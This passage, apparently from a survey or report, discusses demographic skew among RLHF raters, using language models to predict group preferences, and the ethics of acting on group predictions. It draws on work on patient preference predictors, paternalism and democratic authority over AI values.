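The $\sigma^2$ term can be large enough to hide any improvement in predictions for one person, but averaging over 100 people shrinks it to a hundredth of its size. Adding demographics to the prompt left accuracy for individuals at about 59%, but reduced the squared error for whole-population averages from 0.191 to 0.132. Part of the improvement came from correcting the model's tendency to predict that nearly everyone would find a text inoffensive.

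A person's own judgments predict their preferences better than their demographics do. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained Llama 3 8B to predict individual ratings on five tasks, using the same kind of output layer as a reward model and about 147,000 ratings from 2,614 people. For people whose other ratings were in the training data, adding demographics improved predictions, but adding an anonymous identification number for each person improved them much more. Once the model had that number, adding demographics didn't improve predictions further.

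Adding demographics to the text barely improved predictions for people the model had not seen before. Orlikowski and colleagues traced the earlier gains mainly to people with a unique combination of age, gender, race and education. Each of these profiles identified one person, as an ID number would, so the model had learned about individuals and very little about their groups.

*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) reports the strongest result in favour of using demographics. Its method combined attributes including political ideology, education and sexuality to predict how more than 2,000 people would label hate speech. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.725, compared with 0.608 for a model with a separate output for each rater. It had a similar advantage on toxic comments. Sharing information through profiles helped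 because most raters had supplied too few labels to train their separate outputs well.

But nearly all the raters in the hate-speech test had also supplied training labels, and profiles this detailed can identify individuals. The comparison also didn't include a model trained on individual labels with only the text as input. The result supports using rich profiles to get more from sparse data about known raters, and doesn't contradict Orlikowski and colleagues' finding about new raters.

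Demographics appear less useful for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, a task closer to reward modelling. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), adding demographics and experience with AI to a model of people's rankings lowered its accuracy on new rankings by 0.55 percentage points (95% interval 0.26 to 0.85). The model probably overfitted to the extra information. Adding people's written descriptions of themselves made no measurable difference.

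Longer records about a person help models predict that person's survey answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a result in which agents built from interviews scored 0.83 on the General Social Survey, against 0.74 for agents given only demographics. A score of 1 means predicting people's answers as well as their own repeated answers do. But a detailed record also makes people easier to identify. In one of Wang, Shan and Ku's surveys, four demographic details uniquely identified 0.1% of respondents, eight earlier answers identified 18%, and the two combined identified 90%.

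### How many real answers a prediction replaces

Recent models can still provide useful estimates of what groups prefer. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5.5, measures a model's accuracy as the number of real group members whose answers would give an equally good estimate. The table gives the range for GPT and Claude models.

| Source of the group estimate | Party groups in new polls | 20 groups in the General Social Survey |
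|---|---|---|
| Real result for the whole population | 11 | 36 |
| Model's prediction for the group | 8–35 | 21–169 |
| Prediction adjusted to the real overall result | 16–99 | 93–491 |

For a question that divides a group about evenly, a sample of 11 people has a standard error of 15 percentage points, and a sample of 99 has a standard error of 5. The models predicted the older survey better, perhaps because its results were in their training data.

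The adjustment shifts each group prediction by the amount that would correct the population total. This same step made group B's estimate worse in the running example. It worked better in these polls because a model that overestimated support in the population tended to overestimate it in the group too. Asking about both in the same prompt kept the two errors similar, and much of the benefit was lost when they were asked about separately.

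*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) rules out memorised results by making predictions before the survey took place. Simulated respondents correctly predicted which questions would divide groups, and in which direction, on three of four demographic dimensions, but they varied far less than real people did. Even recent models seem better at predicting the direction of a difference than its size.

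### Which errors matter for which response

Correction works best when the model gets only the size of a gap wrong. The tuning factor $\lambda$ from the earlier example shrinks an 80-point predicted gap to the true 35 points, and would enlarge a 7-point gap equally well if the designer allowed values above 1. The serious problem is predicted differences that are unrelated to real ones, because the best $\lambda$ is then about zero and the designer falls back on the human answers, gaining nothing from the model.

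Flattening the differences between groups harms reweighting more than it harms the other approaches. If a model has learned the skewed raters' average and predicts 58% support for X in both groups, the total stays at 58% however the groups are weighted.

A group-conditioned reward works worst when the model reverses the differences between groups. If the model predicted that group A prefers Y and group B prefers X, only 32.75% of people would get the reply they prefer, compared with 50.75% if everyone got Y. Exaggerating the differences doesn't change the choice of reply here, but it hides how many people in each group disagree with that choice. If the model flattens the differences, there is no reason to condition on group.

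A distributional reward and a rule for declining to predict both use the sizes of the predicted shares directly, so exaggerating or flattening those shares distorts the reward and the rule.

### Testing group predictions before use

A good test uses new human answers from a random sample of each group. The questions should be choices between chatbot replies like those the reward model will score, and recent enough that the results can't be in its training data. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting individual, population and group accuracy separately, comparing them with simple baselines, and counting unusable outputs. The most demanding baseline for group predictions applies the real overall result to every group, and a model that can't beat it adds no useful information about group differences.

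The designer should then compare predicted and real gaps across many questions. If $g_q$ is the predicted gap on question $q$ and $G_q$ the real one, the best-fitting multiplier is

$$b = \frac{\sum_q g_q\, G_q}{\sum_q g_q^2}.$$

A value of 1 means the predicted gaps are about the right size on average, a value below 1 means they are exaggerated, and a value above 1 means they are flattened. If every gap were exaggerated as much as in the running example, $b$ would be 0.44. A value near or below zero means the predicted directions are unreliable. The designer should calculate $b$ separately for each pair of groups and type of question, since exaggeration on one topic could cancel out flattening on another.

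With 100 people per group, a gap as large as the one in the example has a standard error of about 6.6 points. That is too imprecise to check small differences on individual questions, but chance errors in the human answers tend to average out over many questions without biasing $b$.

Wang, Shan and Ku suggest a further check for models that receive information about individuals. The designer gives each person a randomly chosen profile but keeps their earlier answers the same. If the predicted differences follow the false profiles more than people's real groups, the model is relying on the profile rather than the person's answers.

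The standard that predictions must meet depends on their use. For a group-conditioned reward, replies chosen using the predictions should satisfy more people in new data than the best single reply does, without leaving any group worse off. For a published distribution, each group's predicted shares should fall within a margin of error that the designer set beforehand. For correction, the predictions only have to save more money than they cost. If a human label costs a dollar or more, as estimated earlier, a prediction as informative as 25 group members' answers saves at least $25 per question for each group. A model can therefore be worth using for correction even if its predictions would be too inaccurate to act on without human answers.

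## Whether acting on an accurate group prediction can still wrong a person

Suppose the designer measures group A perfectly and learns that exactly 65% of its members prefer reply X. A member who gets X because of that figure may still complain of being stereotyped. A rater may have a different complaint, that the designer understood an answer and then chose to discount it. More accurate predictions would satisfy neither of them. (A model that exaggerates group differences would give them further grounds.)

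### Treating users as individuals

People who object to stereotyping usually argue that a system should treat users as individuals. That principle would be too broad if it ruled out every judgment based on group membership. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, describes a lost child in a grocery store who sees a stranger in a uniform and expects help. The child relies on the stranger's apparent group and does nothing wrong. Default replies also rely on facts about other people. A system that gives everyone Y because 50.75% of the population prefer it uses even less information about each user than one that goes by group. Anyone who makes the objection therefore has to explain when relying on a group is wrong.

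Beeghly discusses two philosophical accounts that could explain this. According to Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics. Benjamin Eidelson's account, introduced in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), is based on autonomy, a person's capacity to shape their own life. It requires anyone judging a person to give reasonable weight to relevant, reasonably available evidence of how that person has used this capacity. It also rules out predicting the person's choices in ways that belittle their ability to choose.

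Under both accounts, a system may use group predictions but may not let them override better evidence. In an earlier example, a member of group A made a choice that raised the chance that they prefer Y from 35% to 68%. A system that kept giving them X because of their group would fail Lippert-Rasmussen's test. It would also fail Eidelson's if the choice expressed something important to them, such as a religious commitment, but perhaps not if it only showed a preference for short answers.

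Much depends on what information counts as reasonably available. A chatbot can usually get the information by asking. If a question is worth the user's time, as it was for everyone in group A in the earlier comparison, a system that relies on group membership without asking neglects available information, even though its figures are exact. Not asking is easier to defend when the choice is trivial.

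The accounts differ over which evidence matters. For Lippert-Rasmussen, a user's location or typing speed counts if it helps predict the preference, so a company could cite his account as a reason to collect more data. Eidelson gives special importance to a person's own choices. On his account, someone who has left the religion they grew up in has a strong complaint against a system that still treats them as a member, and the system only needs to let them say they have left.

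Ignoring group membership can also be a mistake. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), Eidelson argues that racial bias can distort the record of a person's achievements, so a fair assessor may have to consider race to read that record correctly. A reward designer would face a similar problem if a judge model scored one group's ordinary way of speaking as rude, because treating everyone's words identically would then misjudge some of the people who wrote them.

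Beeghly doubts that either account fully explains what is wrong with stereotyping. A bigot riding a bus past a gay rights protest might think of the protesters as degenerates. He can't get off to learn about them, so he may satisfy both accounts, yet his judgment is clearly wrong. Similarly, a chatbot's lack of better information is only a partial defence, because a reply that demeans the user's group is still wrong.

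Eidelson also recognises that an action can be disrespectful because of what people take it to mean. Users may resent replies chosen by race even when the inference is sound, because racial sorting has a history that sorting by, say, region often lacks. Designers therefore have reason to treat some labels more cautiously than others, however well those labels predict preferences.

### Counting a rater as a group's representative

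Reweighting also treats people differently by group. In the running example, an answer from group B counts more than three times as much as one from group A. But reweighting requires no guess about what either rater thinks, because it uses the answers they gave. On Eidelson's account, treating people differently by race does not in itself fail to respect them as individuals. The only inference is about how the members of group B whom nobody asked divide as a whole, not what any one of them thinks.

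Some people object to the classification itself. Eidelson quotes Justice Clarence Thomas of the US Supreme Court, who wrote that placing citizens on racial registers "demeans us all" when it affects benefits or burdens. Eidelson thinks that worries about how officials assign people to races are weaker when people can identify themselves or leave the field blank. A designer can offer both options and accept that some raters will be harder to weight.

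Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, distinguish groups that can act, because they have something equivalent to beliefs and intentions, from social categories such as women or Black people, which affect their members' lives but cannot make decisions. People over 50, for example, cannot appoint a spokesperson as a trade union can. A rater from group B therefore supplies one member's answer and has no mandate from the others, so the designer should ask for the rater's own preferences rather than those of people like them.

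Munch and Knudsen add that it can be wrong to overlook a group that does act. If a union has adopted a position on how a chatbot should describe a strike, averaging its members' individual answers would miss that decision.

### Predicting what an incapacitated patient would want

The most developed debate about acting on group predictions comes from medicine. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* begins with a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state who had left no instructions. Her husband and parents disagreed about whether she would have wanted to be kept alive. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, report that a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack decision-making capacity when important choices arise. Relatives usually decide for them, and are supposed to choose what the patient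 would have chosen.

According to a review that Funer and Hempeler cite, relatives are wrong about a third of the time when they predict a patient's treatment preferences. Researchers test this by asking patients what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and asking relatives to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes 16 such studies with 19,526 pairs of answers, mostly about treatment needed to keep the patient alive.

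In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey many people about the treatment they would want and record characteristics such as age, gender, education and religion. A statistical model would then estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would choose. Rid and Wendler argued that the predictor would be at least as accurate as relatives for an average patient, and that many patients would want doctors to use it. In the running example, assuming that each person in group A shares the group's majority preference would be right 65% of the time, about as often as relatives are.

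They suggested three roles for the prediction. It could inform the discussion, serve as a default that relatives can reject, or serve as a default that holds unless there is compelling evidence that it conflicts with the patient's values. Relatives seem to prefer the weaker roles. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made such decisions supported using a predictor, but a major theme was that relatives should determine how to make the decision. Some feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minority groups.

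*Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence* (Sharadin, 2018) compares the proposal with a problem in law. Suppose one company runs 80% of the buses in a town and an unidentified bus injures someone. Many people think a court should not hold the company liable on that figure alone, even though the company was probably responsible. The figure would be the same whichever company's bus was involved. Likewise, group A's 65% points to X whether or not this patient wanted X.

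Sharadin concludes that, whether we accept that bare statistics are a poor basis for a verdict or try to explain that intuition away, we should give the same answer in medicine as in law. The parallel is open to question. A court that finds the evidence inadequate can dismiss the claim, but a doctor has to treat the patient or not, and either may be against the patient's wishes. A chatbot that can't ask the user is in a similar position, since it has to write something.

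Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, points out that designers have to decide which characteristics to include and how to weigh them, and that several reasonable models may result. Suppose 65% of group A prefer X to Y, but only 40% of its members under 30 do. A model that ignores age would predict X for a young member, while one that includes age would predict Y, and both could be accurate about the people they describe. A user who learned this could fairly ask why the system used one group's statistics rather than the other's.

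Other critics argue that even a correct prediction may fail to respect a patient's autonomy. Patients may care about why a decision was made as well as the decision itself, and some would rather have a spouse choose for them than an algorithm. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* summarises Marco Annoni's argument that autonomy involves taking part in the decision, and that no prediction can provide this participation.

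Rid, Wendler and others have responded by proposing a personalised predictor, a language model trained on the patient's own writing and other personal records. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, argue that this would answer some of the criticism by basing predictions on the patient's own values. An early prototype with a similar aim was 70.6% accurate, about as good as relatives or better. Its developers included two critics of the personalised proposal. Personal evidence addresses the complaint about relying on group statistics alone, but it doesn't let the patient take part.

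Funer and Hempeler therefore rank a patient's own instructions above any prediction. Instructions are better evidence of what the patient wanted, and they are also the patient's decision. Drawing on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, they distinguish a deliberate choice from a mere preference. A choice is an act of will, and others have reason to follow it beyond what it reveals about the person's tastes. Predictions are for patients who have left no instructions.

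### Users who can be asked

Most chatbot users can say what they want, so the main justification for the medical predictor does not apply to them. A system that predicts their preferences from their group when it could ask them is using a method meant as a last resort. This is a serious objection to group-conditioned rewards on important matters, even if the group predictions are as accurate as a relative's guess.

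Some guesses are also easier to justify for users than for unconscious patients, who can't object to a mistake. A user can reject a reply and ask for another, and the stakes are usually much lower. But users can object to a group-based guess only if they know about it, and someone who always gets one kind of reply may never learn that other people get a different kind.

Earp and colleagues mention a proposal to have a predictor draft a person's medical instructions, which the person could then edit or approve while still able to. A chatbot could similarly suggest a setting, explain what prompted the suggestion, and wait for confirmation before relying on it. The user would then have made a decision, although people often accept defaults without much thought.

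### Removing errors and overriding preferences

A designer can change a prediction without being paternalistic. Correcting the model's estimate for group A from 90% to 65% brings it closer to what members say they want. If the designer then lowered it to 50% because the group's liking for X seemed foolish, that would override their preference. More human answers could show that the 65% figure was wrong but not the 50% one, because it isn't an estimate of what anyone prefers.

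Philosophers sometimes use "laundering" to mean filtering preferences before counting them. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) gives three kinds of reasons for filtering: preferences can rest on false beliefs, result from bad circumstances, or be hostile to other people.

False beliefs are a fairly modest reason to correct predicted preferences. People say they want accurate answers, but they tend to reward replies that agree with them. Kazeev and Phan note that typical respondents in rich countries underestimate how many of the world's children are vaccinated, so a rater might mark down a reply for giving the correct figure. The least intrusive remedy is to give raters the facts and ask again, which leaves the judgment to them. Kazeev and Phan also consider asking what people would prefer if a belief proved false, but call this only a partial solution because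 existing beliefs still influence the answer. Where it fails, the designer can correct the factual claim without discounting what the rater values.

Preferences adapted to deprivation are harder to deal with. A person who has never had a realistic chance of schooling may say they don't want it, and a system that accepts this may help perpetuate the deprivation. Kazeev and Phan's main example is the use of personal connections to get jobs and services. They describe tolerance of the practice as a rational response to bad institutions, and warn that an AI system trained to accommodate it would strengthen those institutions.

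Their survey evidence only partly supports this. About nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that people commonly get jobs through connections, but people can report a practice without approving of it. Discounting adapted preferences also risks reducing the influence of people who already have little. Someone who uses a connection to get medical care may understand the alternatives better than the designer. A chatbot can tell them about other options without assuming their choice is mistaken.

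Hostile preferences, such as the earlier example of a preference for replies that demean a minority, are the clearest case for exclusion. Excluding them is not really paternalism, because the purpose is to protect other people. Kazeev and Phan argue that representing every group's prejudices offers a choice of biases rather than removing bias.

A designer can exclude hostile views by ruling out demeaning replies, which applies the same rule to every rater. But giving less weight to a whole group because many of its members hold a hostile view also reduces the influence of members who reject it, and so repeats the fault in stereotyping.

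### A method that discounts distinctive choices

In practice, removing error can be hard to distinguish from overriding preferences. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models trained on choices from PRISM for seven countries, including Chile, South Africa and Canada. Each started as a general reward model, which the paper calls the global model and uses to represent mainstream preferences.

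The method has two parts. Filtering removes choices that the global model already predicts well, so training concentrates on what is distinctive about the country. Weighting then reduces the influence of choices that the global model strongly disagrees with. If $g$ is the global model's score for a reply, each choice gets the weight

$$W = \min\left(1,\ e^{(g_{\text{chosen}} - g_{\text{rejected}})/T}\right),$$

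where $T$ controls how quickly the weight falls. With $T = 1$, a choice keeps 76% of its weight if the global model scores the rejected reply 0.28 higher, but only 25% if the difference is 1.4.

The table shows average results across the seven countries for one of the two global models tested. A choice is distinctive if the global model favours the other reply, so the global model scores zero on distinctive choices by definition.

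| Training | Agreement with all choices | Agreement with distinctive choices |
|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 0% |
| Ordinary training on the country's choices | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Weighting alone | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Filtering and weighting | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Compared with ordinary training, weighting alone reduced agreement on distinctive choices by a third but overall agreement by only one point. The overall drop was small because the weighted models agreed more often with choices that the global model already got right. Adding filtering reversed the loss, so the objection to weighting applies less to the full method.

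Oh and colleagues argue that higher agreement on distinctive choices is not necessarily better, because strong disagreement with the global model is more likely to reflect noise or error, while mild disagreement is more likely to be a genuine cultural difference. They also want to prevent harmful or biased preferences from gaining influence in the name of representation. Some of their extreme cases support their view, including a reply about cheesecake with stray computer code attached and a profane, rambling reply to someone who felt unsure about Christmas.

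But the weights measure distance from the global model, not error or harm. One Canadian participant asked how to start learning Japanese at an advanced age and preferred an encouraging reply. The global model strongly favoured a reply that began "I am 58 and have always wanted to learn a new language", as if the chatbot were asking. With $T = 1$, the formula would give the participant's sensible choice a weight of about 0.002.

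Other discounted choices look like ordinary differences of opinion. Another Canadian preferred a reply that declined to judge whether Nietzsche was wrong, and a South African preferred one that called the influence of rich people on government a complex topic. Both choices kept a quarter of their weight. Oh and colleagues say that discounting replies like these stops the model from becoming overly cautious. That may be a good aim, but some participants evidently preferred cautious replies, so here the method overrides their preference instead of removing an error.

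In the running example, this can turn group B's majority into a minority. Suppose the global model scores X one point above Y. The 30% of the group who choose X keep their full weight, while the 70% who choose Y keep 37% of theirs, so the weighted data show 54% support for X. Correction instead treats a large gap between the model and people's answers as a sign that the model needs changing.

A designer worried about noise can check whether people repeat their choices, as in the earlier test for firm preferences, or ask others from the same country. If the concern is harm, the designer can name the kinds of reply to exclude. Either approach gives the rater a reason for the discount beyond the fact that they are unusual.

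### Aspirations instead of observed preferences

Kazeev and Phan would go further and stop using aggregated preferences as the main target. They propose training AI systems to be competent, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Within those limits, systems could still adapt to local customs and to real trade-offs, such as between economic growth and conservation.

Kazeev and Phan's best argument for training a system to be honest is that people already want honesty. Someone who rewards flattery in the moment may sincerely say that they want an honest adviser. Training for honesty then favors one of the person's own preferences over another, which is easier to justify than imposing a value they reject. Kazeev and Phan also recognize that a system judged only by results might learn to deceive people for their own good, for example by overstating a treatment's benefits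 so that patients keep taking it. They rule this out by requiring honesty even when deception would lead to better results.

Kazeev and Phan's proposal does less to exclude hostile preferences than they suggest. They cite support for hitting children as an example of what AI systems should not endorse, but by their own figures corporal punishment at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions. A chatbot could recommend it there without breaking the law or lying. Competence would rule it out only if the child's welfare were part of the goal, and Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine how to measure success. A separate rule against harming others would exclude such preferences more directly.

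The limits also don't affect most demographic skew. Accuracy would exclude X if it contained a false claim, no matter how many people liked it. But if X and Y differed only in how much importance they gave to family duty, both would be acceptable, and the designer would still have to decide how to divide the replies between groups A and B.

### Which responses the objections reach

The objections apply to some of the five responses much more than to others.

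| Response | Stereotyping and bare statistics | Paternalism |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Little, because it estimates averages from people's own answers | Only if the designer discounts some of those answers |
| Reweighting | Little, though some raters may object to classification by group | Only if the weights depend on what raters chose |
| Group-conditioned reward | Directly, because a fact about others decides what a user gets | If the designer discounts a group's distinctive choices |
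| Distributional reward model | Only if a group's shares decide an individual's reply | If the designer removes unusual but harmless preferences |
| Declining to predict | Hardly at all, because it makes no guess about the user | If a rule imposes balance on someone who has asked for one side |

A group-conditioned reward can avoid much of the stereotyping objection if group membership supplies only a starting guess, users know about that guess, and their own choices can replace it. Without those safeguards, using the reward wrongs some users even when the resulting replies satisfy more people than any single reply could.

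## Who has the authority to decide whose preferences count

Whether raters can fairly object when a developer discounts their answers depends on what the answers were for. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designer's judgement to cases the designer has no time to decide. They can supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community prefers. Or they can exercise authority, in which case their answers give the developer a reason to act even if the developer disagrees. Demographic skew is a different problem in each role, but developers seldom say which one they intend.

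### Three roles for a rater

Coyne's clearest example of extension is OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. OpenAI's researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they generally turned away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In this role, skew matters only if it pulls the answers away from the designer's view. A pool that is 80% group A is not a problem for a designer who prefers reply X. If the designer prefers Y, clearer instructions would solve the problem, but adjusting the pool to match census figures would not.

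When raters supply evidence about what the population prefers, skew is a measurement error. The raters' 58% support for X is 8.75 points too high, and reweighting removes the excess. Evidence about facts, such as which replies cause harm, needs a different pool of raters. Coyne argues that a wide range of raters matters more for that question than exact population shares, because people in a particular situation may notice harms that others miss.

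If counting people's preferences gives them authority over a decision, demographic skew divides that authority unfairly. If group A makes up 55% of the population but 80% of the raters, and group B makes up the rest, each member of group A has 1.45 times an equal say and each member of group B has 0.44 times. This is unfair even if it doesn't change the result. If 65% of both groups preferred X, the unweighted total would be correct, but group B would still have less than half its fair say.

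A developer can treat raters as both evidence and authority, and the two roles can support each other. People accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to get the facts right and partly because jurors are chosen by lot. Using raters as an authority conflicts with using them to extend the designer's judgment, because removing raters who disagree with the designer destroys the independence that gives a panel its authority. The method of Oh and colleagues has the same problem, since it discounts choices that strongly conflict with a general reward model's scores. Coyne also warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company advertises independent raters but keeps control of the result, and so appears to share the blame for harmful replies.

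Coyne would decide who or what settles a question by the kind of question it is. A company may choose whether its chatbot sounds excited or neutral, because it has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. Judging whether a response is offensive requires evidence about community standards, while judging a medication dose requires factual evidence. Coyne thinks the public should have authority over how a chatbot handles political controversy, where reasonable people persistently disagree. This division is sensible, but tone is a less private matter than Coyne allows, because a company that treats one group's ordinary way of speaking as rude is also making a decision about that group.

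### Whether a prediction can carry authority

Coyne suggests that raters have authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the public and the developer agrees to be bound by them. Predicted preferences meet neither condition, because the people concerned have not taken part. Authority depends on who gives an answer, and a prediction only estimates what the answer would be. Just as a perfect election forecast would not put anyone in office, a model that predicted 49.25% support for X exactly would provide excellent evidence, but no member of either group would have decided anything.

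A model can act on people's authority when it applies a decision they made. In Collective Constitutional AI, a representative group of the public chooses the principles for Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, so the model applies the group's judgement instead of the company's. The model can still interpret the principles in a skewed way, so the group would need to check a sample of its verdicts.

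*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes another option, in which every citizen controls an AI agent that could vote for them. As evidence of public interest, it cites a study in which more than 60% of people would approve of giving AI 25% of the weight in political decisions and politicians the rest. That is a different proposal, though, because the AI would have its own vote instead of representing individual citizens.

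Political theorists distinguish delegates, who act as their constituents would, from trustees, who follow their own view of what is best. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) applies the distinction to AI representatives. An agent that someone has briefed is a delegate, but a model that predicts a group's preferences only imitates one, because nobody appointed it.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested briefed agents with 746 Americans. Each participant helped divide a budget among four AI safety priorities in three ways, each on a different randomly chosen topic. In the first, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents that played invented people. In the second, an agent interviewed the participant and then took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed the participant and wrote the policy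 alone.

Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for the agent and 6.1 for the single AI. On these ratings, the agent closed a little over half of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct participation, but on a separate questionnaire it closed 68%. Participants judged the agent process about as fair as taking part themselves and generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately.

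These results support using proxies that people have instructed, but not predicting the preferences of people nobody asked. The comparison also slightly favors the agents, because "direct" discussion meant talking to machines. When Anthis and colleagues asked participants to compare agents with a discussion among humans, opinion split evenly. Participants also changed their own budgets more after direct discussion, by an average of 15.4 points, than after the agents' discussion, by 13.9, and an agent represents the view its owner held before the discussion began.

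Proxies can also reintroduce skew in another form. In 5,947 discussions among agents for simulated people, an agent moved the final budget closer to its owner's wishes if the owner had told it to write at length, cooperate less or state exact figures. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence. A system could therefore give every group its exact share of agents and still favour people who write better instructions or use a better model. Four in five participants were at least moderately worried about this kind of manipulation. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input, not replace it.

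Panels made entirely of predictions do much worse. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), six recent models answered eight policy questions as Korean citizens. Their answers differed from national survey results by 23 to 31 points on average, and no model got the direction of group differences right in more than 51 of 110 comparisons.

The researchers then recreated a real exercise from 2017, in which a panel of South Koreans considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Each model simulated 498 agents based on real respondents' records. After reading materials and discussing the question for three days, 59.2% of the human panellists who chose a side favoured resuming. After the simulated discussions, all six models produced a majority for halting. The results were similar when agents never saw one another's arguments, so the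 discussion had little effect on the result. The simulation was much simpler than the real event, which had expert presentations and moderators. Even so, a government that relied on any of the six models would have received the opposite recommendation from the human panel's.

Jang and colleagues suggest using such simulations to bring out arguments for people to consider, but they had no benchmark for testing how well this works. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) warns that institutions may prefer a simulated public because real participation is slower, more expensive and more likely to produce resistance; institutions are most tempted to do this when consultation matters most.

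A moderate position is that predictions may inform a decision but people should make it. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, say that computed summaries of public opinion should serve as compasses and never as binding decisions. One of their reasons is that there is no single collective will to compute. Suppose seven voters rank three options. Four rank them a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, b, a. Option a has the most first choices, but b wins the Borda count by 9 points to 8. Both rules are defensible, and the votes don't determine which to use.

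Revel and Pénigaud's other reason applies even to perfect predictions, and it implies that greater accuracy could make a predicted public more dangerous. If the owners of a summary could claim that it expresses exactly what the people want, they could tell objectors that they were opposing their own will. Revel and Pénigaud argue that citizens keep their power partly because nobody can make that claim, so everyone can go on disputing what the public wants.

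Following this advice would require developers to change how they build rewards, because training acts on a reward automatically, millions of times. A prediction can inform a human decision only if someone sees the predicted split on a contested topic, chooses how the reward will treat it, and is named as responsible for that choice before training starts.

### Better results or a fair procedure

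A company could ask why the public should decide an AI system's values at all. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, compare letting affected people set those values with leaving the task to experts in ethics. They distinguish the claim that public decisions have better outcomes from the claim that they are fairer regardless of outcome.

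One argument for better results is that people know their own interests. Another is Condorcet's jury theorem. If $n$ people vote independently, with $n$ odd, and each is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

With $p = 0.55$, this is about 84% for 101 voters and 99.9% for 1,001. With $p = 0.45$, it is 16% for 101 voters and falls as more people vote.

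The theorem gives little support to predicted preferences. A thousand labels from one language model don't count as a thousand independent votes, because the model repeats its mistakes. The theorem could also support a vote among experts. And it assumes a right answer, which a choice between X and Y may not have. Steingrüber and Baum observe that many people favour public decisions precisely because they doubt that such questions have a right answer.

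The argument from fairness starts from that doubt. If nobody can show that a set of values is correct, imposing it on people needs some other justification, and their participation might provide one. Steingrüber and Baum take the threat to be coercion. Their example is a shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat. To defend public control on this ground, they say, its supporters have to show four things:

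- An AI system's values can coerce its users.
- That coercion would be unjustified.
- A democratic procedure would justify it.
- Experts could not prevent or justify it in some other way.

Each step is open to challenge. A user who can easily switch to another assistant, or buy the meat in person, is no more coerced than a customer of a vegan shop. The claim that coercion is wrong is a moral claim, which is hard to reconcile with deep moral uncertainty. Any vote needs rules, such as equal votes for everyone, and the vote can't justify its own rules. Experts could prevent coercion by ensuring that people can choose among several differently aligned systems. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that a mixture of expert judgement, public input and protection against monopoly is probably best, at least for some uses.

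Being able to switch companies is less helpful to people affected by demographic skew. If different reward models tend to fit the same income brackets and political parties worst, as Elle found, someone badly served by one company would often be served no better by another. Still, a reply that suits someone slightly less well is hardly coercion. The argument is strongest for refusals and for systems that people have to use at work or to reach public services.

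Kazeev and Phan point out that a legitimate process can still produce bad results, since majorities have often supported exclusionary rules. They also deny that current training is democratic, because "aggregate preference" in practice means the preferences of the people the annotation budget happened to cover. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), an analysis of the PRISM data, calls the labs' present role a "private, unaccountable sovereignty". OpenAI and Anthropic have both run public deliberations about values, but according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), neither has fully incorporated the results into its models.

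### Whether resembling the public confers legitimacy

Population weights and quota panels make raters resemble the public, but that does not necessarily mean they can speak for it. Political theorists call representation based on resemblance "descriptive representation". Jane Mansbridge gave it a conditional defence in a 1999 article. She thought it most valuable where a group distrusts outsiders, or where its interests have not yet been clearly expressed, because shared experience helps a representative respond to new issues. Predicted preferences are also likely to be weakest in these cases, because a model can learn a group's views only from what people have already said, while a rater from the group can react to something new.

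The debate centres on mini-publics, such as citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen citizens study and discuss an issue before judging it. *Democratic Equality and the Elected Avatars of the People* argues that large mini-publics collectively represent the people, whereas elected politicians become the people's social superiors. Hélène Landemore defends inclusive deliberation by its results. As Anthis and colleagues summarise her view, a group that thinks in diverse ways can outperform a smaller group of experts, although later work suggests that the benefit shrinks as problems become larger and more complex. But these gains come from people exchanging ideas, and raters usually work alone, so a representative dataset has the composition of a citizens' assembly without the discussion.

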